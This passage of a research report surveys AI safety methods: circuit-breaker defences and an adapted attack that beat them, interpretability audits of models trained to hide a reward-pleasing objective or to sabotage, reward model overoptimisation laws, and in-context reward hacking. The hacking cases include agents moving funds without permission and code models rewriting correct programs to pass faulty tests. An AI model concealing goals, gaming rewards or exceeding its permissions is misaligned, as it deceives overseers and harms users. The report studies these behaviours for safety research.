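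The method uses two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text as the model that is changing. If r₀ and r are the representations of a harmful text in the frozen and changing models, and s₀ and s are those of a harmless text, training minimises

a × max(0, cos(r₀, r)) + b × ‖s₀ − s‖

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model's state on harmful text away from the state that used to produce such text, until the two are at right angles. The second term penalises any change on harmless text. The weights a and b start with all the emphasis on the first term and end with equal emphasis on both.

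Zou and colleagues compared results under ten conditions, nine of which were attacks. MT-Bench tests general ability and is scored out of 10.

| Model and training | Average rate of harmful compliance | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained to refuse | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, trained against known attacks | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B, with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to refuse | 38.1% | 8.05 |
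| Llama 3 8B, with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 |

This was a large improvement with almost no loss of ability, but the defence did not hold against every attacker. One of the nine attacks adjusts the numbers that encode the input, which requires access to the model's weights. Later in 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler reported that a few simple changes to this attack raised its success rate to 100%. The attack is less of a threat to a company that keeps its weights private, but the original tests still overestimated how well the defence would withstand an attacker who adapted to it.

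Circuit breakers are nonetheless actionable by this report's standard. Other teams could follow the method, and the claimed success rates were precise enough for Schwinn and Geisler to show that one rate was too optimistic.

### Features, attribution graphs and audits

Biology-style researchers often share Hendrycks's premise that neural networks are complex systems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare language models to living organisms, which they describe as complex systems shaped by evolution. They conclude that the field needs a better microscope for looking inside models. Researchers can therefore agree that networks are complex and still disagree about whether to study them from the top down or the bottom up.

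The microscope has to deal with the fact that single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate them. It turns the activations x of one layer into a much longer list z, whose entries researchers call features, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. If x′ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

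‖x − x′‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features at a time, with λ setting the balance. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 features, but only around ten are active on a typical token. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and label the feature, for example as "Texas".

Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used a related device with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first built a replacement model, in which features replace many of the original neurons. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, dropped the minor influences and grouped features with similar meanings. The resulting attribution graph includes "error nodes", which show where the replacement model fails to match the original,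 so a reader can see how incomplete the explanation is.

Researchers asked Claude to complete a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In a graph of the replacement model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". This graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers then intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

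The researchers also found that Claude sometimes plans ahead when writing rhyming poems. At the end of one line, it activated features for words that could end the next, and suppressing or replacing these features changed the rhyme. They found such plans in about half of the poems they examined. The graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as selected successes. That rate is low for a safety check, because an auditor cannot examine only the prompts that are easy to explain.

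A 2025 experiment at Anthropic tested whether such tools could help to find a problem that somebody had hidden. Researchers taught a language model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model went on to exploit errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it seemed to have acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models, which it concealed. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The fourth team, which could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

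The outcome shows that access helps, but not how much of the benefit came from the autoencoders and how much from the training data. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* points out that teams also differ in skill, and that nobody can replay the same game without already knowing the answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model and its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could try.

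Researchers can repeat an auditing game as often as they like when the auditor is automated. In a March 2026 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave an AI agent tools for finding hidden behaviours in models trained to have them. Tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that examined it only from the outside. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations.

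Anthropic (2026) used an interpretability technique it calls natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and says the technique helped. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two models are trained to make the rebuilt activation accurate, and the descriptions become more informative as training proceeds. The technique has features of both approaches. It describes a whole pattern of activity, as representation engineers recommend, but learns its descriptions without being told which concept to look for, as a sparse autoencoder does.

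Plausible descriptions may still be wrong in places, since a reconstruction can be accurate even if some of the words are false. To measure what such tools add, a company could run the same audit with and without them. Anthropic already has a suitable setting from another experiment, in which it gave a human auditor five models to examine with a light version of its pre-deployment audit. Three had been trained to sabotage the company's work, and the auditor did not know which. These three had not been trained to hide the sabotage, so a harder version would be needed to test how well the tools work when models do hide it.

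### Comparisons on the same tasks

Hendrycks and Hiscott rely most directly on evidence from Google DeepMind. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on its interpretability team reported a comparison of sparse autoencoders with a linear probe for detecting harmful requests from a model's activations. A linear probe learns a weight for every unit from labelled examples and adds up the weighted activations. It is a simple way to read a direction, and it is much older than representation engineering.

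They trained both methods on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on others that included unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as one asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored more than 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts.

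A detector based on a single autoencoder feature was much worse. One that combined about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a few meaningful features to generalise better than a mixture of everything. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. One of the most useful features for telling the two classes apart responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting the data helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also detect such flaws, and that adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement.

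Two published versions of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article differ on what DeepMind did next. In the newsletter version, the company was deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability". In the AI Frontiers web version (2025), its researchers were deprioritising sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which the article calls their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability. The web version is closer to the truth. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They intended to keep SAEs as a tool and said explicitly that they were not committing to giving up on them. Their next projects included finding out what changes inside a model during further training and studying models built to deceive, both of which are still attempts to understand the inside of a network.

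*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison. It tested how well each method could detect a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in a text, and how well it could make a model bring the concept into its answers (steering). The tests covered 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, on fluency and on whether it followed the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores zero.

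| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
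| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

These results don't fully support either side. Simple directions beat autoencoders at detection, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But LAT, the method from the original representation engineering paper, was only slightly better than autoencoders at detection and slightly worse at steering. Prompting steered the model better than any other method. The linear probe was among the best at detection but among the worst at steering, which supports the warning that reading and control are different problems.

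The comparison was not entirely fair to LAT or the autoencoders. Wu and colleagues paired LAT's examples at random, although Zou and colleagues had reported better results when paired examples differed only in the concept. Another AI system had labeled the autoencoders' features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were at least partly to blame for the autoencoders' performance.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels by matching features to the tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They kept at most the 50 best matches for each forum and adjusted the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the autoencoders then steered about as well as fine-tuning had in AxBench. Prompting was still better, and Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a form of "controlled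 damage" to the model. Because they selected the best matches, they showed only that some features steer well, and a developer who needs to control a particular concept may not find a suitable feature among them.

Matched pairs, which LAT had lacked in AxBench, were evidently not enough to make it a reliable control. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave LAT pairs consisting of the same question with and without an instruction, such as to answer in lower case. The study then steered three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters towards obeying the instruction without showing it to them. The best internal method on each model succeeded 28% to 39% of the time, compared with 90% to 96% when the models were given the instruction. When the task was to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", every internal method failed every time.

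Steering could also reduce accuracy. On Llama 3.1, steering along one direction shortened the model's reasoning by 23% but lowered its accuracy from 51% to 34%. Asking for shorter reasoning shortened it by 30% and lowered accuracy only to 47%. LAT did best at helping models recognise unsafe actions by an AI agent. It beat prompting by 1.4 percentage points on one model and 2.3 on another but trailed by 5 on the third, and the best of these scores was only about 51%. No method was best on every task, including autoencoders, which Cai and colleagues tried on only one model.

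Prompting has an unfair advantage in these tests because developers train models to follow written instructions, but it should still be included because it is what a developer would otherwise use. A better objection is that the tasks mostly concern things that are visible in the text. A company that suspects a model of hiding an objective cannot rely on asking it, and a jailbreak may override an instruction to behave. Looking inside a model is most justified in such situations, which the auditing experiments imitate but AxBench does not.

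### Judging methods by results

In late 2025, DeepMind's team made this kind of comparison the basis of its research. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained that the team was moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. It would instead choose concrete problems on the way to safe advanced AI, find a present-day task to stand in for each, and judge methods by how well they did on that task. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, where simply steering a Claude Sonnet model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

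*Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) describes the approach as using light tools, such as steering and probes, instead of trying to explain the whole network. It estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way. It lists the auditing experiment among their results, so the category includes researchers who use sparse autoencoders when those tools help.

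Later work partly supports Hendrycks's view. The 2023 paper on representation engineering expressed doubt that anyone could fully explain a network in terms of circuits, even in principle, and two years later a leading team stopped aiming for a full explanation. Several of the tools the team now prefers work on patterns across many units. But the team changed course because its methods had performed worse than simple alternatives, which does not show that networks are too complex for those methods.

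Smith and colleagues considered several reasons why the autoencoders did worse than linear probes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would struggle. Or the concepts may be there, but current autoencoders may learn them badly. The first explanation would support Hendrycks, while the second would make this an engineering problem. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that engineering is part of the problem, at least for steering, since they got much better performance from existing autoencoders by choosing and labelling features differently. If better autoencoders eventually match linear probes on unfamiliar prompts, the first explanation will look wrong for harmful intent too.

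Judging methods by results also makes it less important to decide who is right about complexity. A company that wants to detect harmful requests can try a probe and an autoencoder on the same prompts and keep the better one. The complex-systems framing could still help by suggesting what to try first. Someone following Hendrycks's advice would have been right to look for directions across many units to detect harmful requests, but would have had no reason to expect that written instructions would usually work better than those directions for controlling a model.

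## Physics-style laws and theories of learning

Comparisons such as AxBench rank methods on tasks that researchers have already tested. Physics-style researchers want formulas that also cover untested cases, and they have found such a formula for one well-known maxim.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In alignment, the measure is often a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers adjust a language model until its answers score well, but because the reward model is imperfect, pushing the score too high can make the answers worse. Developers can anticipate this problem from Goodhart's law, but they also need to know at what score the answers start to get worse, which the law doesn't specify.

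### From a maxim to a curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge answers at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

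The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection. The model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. As n grows, the chosen answers move further from what the model would normally write. The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. It is 0 for a single answer and about 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues took its square root, d, and found that the gold score, counted from the score of the unoptimised model, follows

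R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the rate at which quality improves at first, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the score peaks at α²/(4β). The gain is lost at twice that distance, d = α/β, and optimising further leaves the score lower than if the developer had not optimised at all. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10.

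Working back from d to n shows how much β matters (α is 1 throughout, and the values are illustrative):

| β | Highest score | Answers per question at the peak | Answers per question when the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | about 200 billion | about 7 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | about 150 | about 24 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | about 6 | about 150 |

A developer with the first proxy need never worry about best-of-n. One with the third should stop at six answers.

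Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead of selecting among its answers, and follows a different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d). The gain peaks, then falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope approaches infinity.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used best-of-n data up to n = 1,000 to choose a curve relating the score from a gold-standard reward model to the amount of optimization against a proxy. The curve still fitted when the experiment was extended to n = 60,000, a prediction that could have failed. The paper also found that β, the coefficient for how strongly over-optimization lowers the gold-standard score, falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger, so a developer can estimate the curve's peak for a reward model before building it.

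The formula also raises a question that is easy to miss in the maxim, which is why quality should fall instead of just levelling off. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus random noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Answers that score 4 points above average on the proxy then have true scores that are, on average, 2 points above the mean. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but harder selection still improves the answers. For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the answers that optimisation favours. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

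### How far the curve holds

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula has also worked outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality, and the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

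Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and tested it. If answers vary in quality along a bell curve, the best of n random answers beats the average by roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations. This accounts for the early part of the curve, where the gain is proportional to d. But M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nobody can reliably pick out good answers that the comparisons tell them nothing about. The largest possible gain therefore grows roughly as

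√(min(log M, KL))

The practical advice is to let the divergence grow slowly, only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. If the best gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise that gain by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peak score, far more than a straight line or a square root. A plain log M did almost as well, and for the smallest proxies the experiment could not distinguish the two. The researchers have not yet tested the formula on human preferences.

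Other results limit when Goodhart's law applies. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that for best-of-n and several similar methods, true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. It may rise and then fall, as the law suggests, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case of steady improvement. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting by it does no harm.

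The effect of optimising a proxy depends heavily on how extreme its errors can be. Developers usually try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Suppose a model gives a certain useless answer one time in a million, and the proxy overrates that answer by 1,000 points. If training raises its frequency to one in a thousand, the average proxy score rises by about 1 while the answers get no better. The divergence is only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers, so the penalty would be very small.

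Kwa and colleagues showed that loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They doubt that errors are unrelated to quality, and the declines Gao and colleagues measured support that doubt.

Gao and colleagues also used their law to analyse a common remedy for over-optimisation, collecting new preferences and training a new reward model at intervals. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the final score, so a second round would add 0.69βd and a fourth only 0.29βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round and that the improvements began to level off after three. The formula predicts both the improvement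 and the slowing, though a logarithm keeps growing. Gao and colleagues had expected their result to break down beyond some number of rounds.

They also found weak evidence that two reward models that predict preferences equally well will hold up equally well under optimisation, but more recent results count against this. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, some by reasoning first and others by answering at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every model size. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the quick judges produced the better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Raychev and colleagues present their curves as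 descriptions of their own experiments, not as a universal law.

Developers can use this work: Khalaf and colleagues supply an algorithm that takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and finds the setting at which true quality peaks. However, it needs true scores, and in most of these experiments those scores came from another model. Gao and colleagues identify a second gap, between the labels and what people want. If the people who label answers like flattery, a gold model trained on their labels will reward it too, and the gold score could rise while the model being trained becomes a flatterer. They also warn that the law may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

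### Singular learning theory

Two models with the same score may have learned different things. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than twenty years, offers a way to compare the solutions that training might find.

Training reduces a network's loss, a measure of its error. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. At the bottom of a valley, some small changes to the weights raise the loss and others leave it unchanged. The more freely the weights can change without raising the loss, the simpler the solution is in Watanabe's sense.

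The local learning coefficient, λ, puts a number on this. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) defines it through the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the bottom. As ε shrinks, and leaving aside a factor that changes more slowly,

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ

where c is a constant. Take a network with two weights, x and y. If its loss is x² + y², the settings within ε of the bottom form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If its loss is x², then y makes no difference, and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the strip only by a factor of 10. In a classical statistical model, λ is always half the number of parameters, as it is for the disc. In a neural network it also depends on the data, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains.

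Researchers can't measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions, so they nudge the weights at random, keeping close to the trained setting and favouring low loss, and record how much the loss typically rises. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate of λ. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies the idea to single attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one word to another.

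The coefficient matters because of a trade-off that Watanabe proved for Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data. After n examples, the learner favours the region with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss there. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 30. After 10,000 examples, the totals are about 5,092 and 5,176, so the simple solution wins. After 40,000 they are about 20,106 and 19,918, and the complicated one wins. The switch comes at roughly 20,000 examples and can be abrupt, which makes it a phase transition.

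Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in a small language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ throughout training and marked a boundary wherever the curve briefly went flat, which divided training into five stages. They then used other measurements to check what the model was learning in each stage. It first learned pairs of words that often occur together, then longer common phrases. In the next two stages it built an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again.

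Most of the boundaries matched changes inside the model, and similar ones appeared when Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points. In a second, even smaller model, standard measures of the landscape's curvature did not show clear boundaries. The coefficient therefore passes the measurement test. The result is weaker as a prediction. It could have failed, since the boundaries could have fallen where little was changing, but the theory did not specify in advance what the model would learn or when. The theorem also describes Bayesian learning, which is not how developers train networks, so Hoogland and colleagues rely on an analogy between the two processes.

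*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the trade-off to alignment. Most alignment techniques work by changing what a model is trained on, so they shape its internal structure only indirectly. Suppose the developer intended the complicated solution in the example, and the simple one is a crude substitute that mostly gives the same answers. Training may then settle on the substitute even though the intended solution fits the data better. Tests that resemble the training data may not reveal the problem, because the two solutions behave differently mainly in situations that neither the training nor the tests included.

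The formula also implies that, as with mesa-optimisation, the developer needs examples on which the two solutions disagree. If they fit the training data equally well, the difference between their totals is 20 log n in favour of the simple one, so more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for it. Adding enough examples on which they disagree to double the gap in loss, from 0.01 to 0.02, would move the switch from about 20,000 examples to about 9,000. But nobody can yet write down the weights of an "aligned solution" in a real language model, so nobody can calculate its coefficient. *You Are What You Eat* argues for a research programme, and no experiment yet supports its safety application.

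### Belief states in a transformer

Computational mechanics has closer ties to complexity science. The physicist James Crutchfield and others developed it to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, partly in work published through the Santa Fe Institute. It describes what an observer must keep track of to predict a process as well as possible.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain it with a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where the machine is in its cycle. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities:

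| Digits seen so far | Machine will print 0 | Machine will print 1 | Machine will print at random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The three probabilities in the middle columns are the observer's belief state. The last two rows give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for the digit after that, which is certain to be 0 in the first of these rows and has a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. An observer who remembered only the forecast for the next digit would predict later digits less accurately.

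Since the three probabilities add up to 1, we can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. For the main experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three possible output symbols. Its belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They calculated this pattern from the process alone. They hypothesized that a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol would contain the same pattern, and that a linear map from its activations would recover it.

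Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of Mess3, recorded the 64 numbers in its last layer for each input, and used linear regression to find the two-dimensional view that best matched the calculated beliefs. That view showed the fractal. To test whether the regression could have produced any shape from 64 numbers, they fitted it on a fifth of the data, and it still worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a blob in the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the network's design alone did not produce it.

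A second process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. The expected pattern appeared across all the transformer's layers together, but not in any single layer. Distances between points in the network closely matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95), but were poorly explained by differences between next-symbol forecasts (R² of 0.31). The network had kept information about the more distant future, although it was not directly trained to do so.

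This prediction could easily have failed. Someone has since built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without a linear map of the beliefs, so a network doesn't need such a map to predict well. Another researcher has found the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time.

The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For ordinary language, the belief states would need more dimensions than a transformer has, so a real model would have to compress them, and the theory does not yet predict how. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses the pattern. To test that, a biology-style researcher would want to alter the stored belief and see whether the next prediction changes to match.

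This result challenges the claim that complexity science makes no testable predictions about neural networks. Supporters of the complex-systems framing can fairly claim credit for it, because the theory came out of their field and two of the researchers worked at PIBBSS, the programme that Ammann co-founded. It fits Kulveit's version of the framing, in which complexity science is physics applied to new subjects. It doesn't support Gall's aphorisms, which played no part in it. It also doesn't count against reductionism, because Shai and colleagues specified a process completely and derived the pattern from its parts. Physicists and statisticians can also claim some credit. The rule for updating beliefs is ordinary Bayesian statistics, which people were applying to hidden processes long before transformers existed. Computational mechanics contributed the argument that a good predictor must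 preserve every distinction that matters to the future, which gave Shai and colleagues a reason to look for the pattern.

The theory's use for alignment is still a hope. Shai and colleagues expect it to predict how quickly a model infers what kind of user it has. Auditors would also want to know how quickly a model infers whether it is being tested.

### A general theory, and its distance from values

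Simon and colleagues make the broadest recent claim for physics-style research, arguing that a scientific theory of deep learning is forming. Their argument draws on several of these lines of research. They point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits in which a network becomes infinitely large, simple empirical laws, rules for choosing training settings, and behaviour that very different networks share. They see singular learning theory as pursuing the same goal with other tools.

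One example shows how exact a law of learning can be. Sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves upward in its most curved direction. When a developer trains a network on all its data at once with learning rate η, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. For a learning rate of 0.01, that is 200. Simple algebra explains part of the reason. In a valley with sharpness s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. At a sharpness of 150, this factor is −0.5, so the network gets closer to the bottom with each step, but at 250 it is −1.5, so each step overshoots by more than the last. In real networks, the overshooting pushes the weights towards regions where the sharpness is lower.

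The best-known laws are the scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size and to the amounts of data and computation used in training. Simon and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably predict the exponents in realistic cases, and they list this among the problems they hope to see solved within a decade.

They also state what would refute one of their assumptions, that a finite network approximates an infinite one, as a grid of points approximates a smooth surface. The assumption would be false if making a network smaller brought some general benefit that nothing else could provide. Few of the maxims come with a condition that would refute them.

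*Quick Paper Review* describes their paper as more of a manifesto than a neutral assessment, and adds that, apart from three or four groups, independent AI safety researchers gave up on such a theory long ago. Even Imbue, the company where Simon works, acknowledged in its announcement that no unified framework yet predicts a network's behaviour from first principles.

For alignment, the more serious objection is that these results concern either small models or quantities such as loss, rather than what a model values. Simon and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish a physics, a biology and a psychology of deep learning, and place their own work, the physics, furthest from the psychology, which covers a model's personality and goals. They expect the physics to help indirectly, for instance by establishing when a network will represent concepts as directions, which representation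 engineers now take for granted. They also think regulators will struggle to govern a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They answer the suggestion that AI will understand itself before people do by arguing that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can read, even if an AI system discovers it first.

The objection is right about loss. A scaling law may forecast a model's loss very accurately, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that two models with equal loss can behave differently in new situations. For example, one might give honest answers and the other flattering ones. The law of Gao and colleagues is more relevant to alignment because it concerns the gap between what a developer rewards and what they want, though it captures that gap only as far as another model can score it.

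Singular learning theory could be tested on the harder question of which values a model learns. Researchers could build one honest model and one flattering model, and estimate the learning coefficient of each. They could then train other small models on conversations in which honest and flattering answers earn the same reward, and use the theory to predict which habit these models pick up before testing them on questions where the two habits lead to different answers. If the predictions did no better than guessing across a few dozen models, the coefficient would be a poor guide to values, even if it marks the stages of learning grammar well.

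## Experiments on feedback loops and groups of AI systems

Learning coefficients and reward curves describe one network at a time. Complex-systems thinking should be most useful where AI systems are designed to interact, because the outcome there depends on how they affect one another. If it is useful, experiments on such systems should reveal effects that tests of a single model miss. The case for it would be stronger if finding those effects required the mathematics of complex systems and not just an ordinary controlled comparison, and if developers could act on the results.

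### Models that read the results of their own actions

An agent that posts on social media may read the replies before it posts again, so each post affects the text it responds to next. Its behaviour can shift even though its weights stay the same. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, explains that models adapt to feedback in their context (the text they are given), which is called in-context reinforcement learning.

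Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Steinhardt studied the harm this can do in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success in a way its designer did not want. It usually develops during training, but Pan and colleagues showed that a deployed model can also start reward hacking when feedback keeps pushing the model towards a goal that omits something important.

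"Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" distinguishes two mechanisms. In output refinement, the model keeps revising the same kind of output. For example, an agent that sees which of its posts drew the most engagement can write more engaging posts that are also more toxic. In policy refinement, the model changes its approach after meeting an obstacle. For example, an agent told to pay an invoice may find too little money in the account, then move funds from another account without permission.

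A test that scores one answer to each prompt would miss both, because it ends before any feedback arrives. Suppose 1% of an agent's posts are harmful at first and each round of feedback raises that share by a fifth. A single-round test would measure 1%, but after 15 rounds the share would be about 15%. Pan and colleagues advised evaluators to run more rounds of feedback, simulate more kinds of feedback loop and insert unusual events. This advice is far more specific than Steinhardt's 2023 warning about feedback loops, and a developer can follow it without any mathematics from complexity science.

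*COBALT* (2026) tested how models that write code respond to one unusual event, incorrect feedback. The models could change their programs but not the tests that checked them, so the right response to a faulty test was to leave a correct program alone. Even the latest models often changed correct programs to satisfy faulty tests. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it.

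A feedback loop can also run through users and further training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a model partly to earn "love" reactions from users, who had often given them to phrases such as "bye, sending love!". The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the researchers put moderate weight on earning reactions, and to 2.8% with heavy weight. They could limit the effect just by trying several weights.

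### A bias that appears in the group

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested how a group of models settles on a convention. They used the naming game, which other researchers had already studied with people and in theory. The main experiment had 24 copies of one model. At each step, two random agents each picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

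Every group converged on a single letter, even though nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group. For three of the four models, this happened within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

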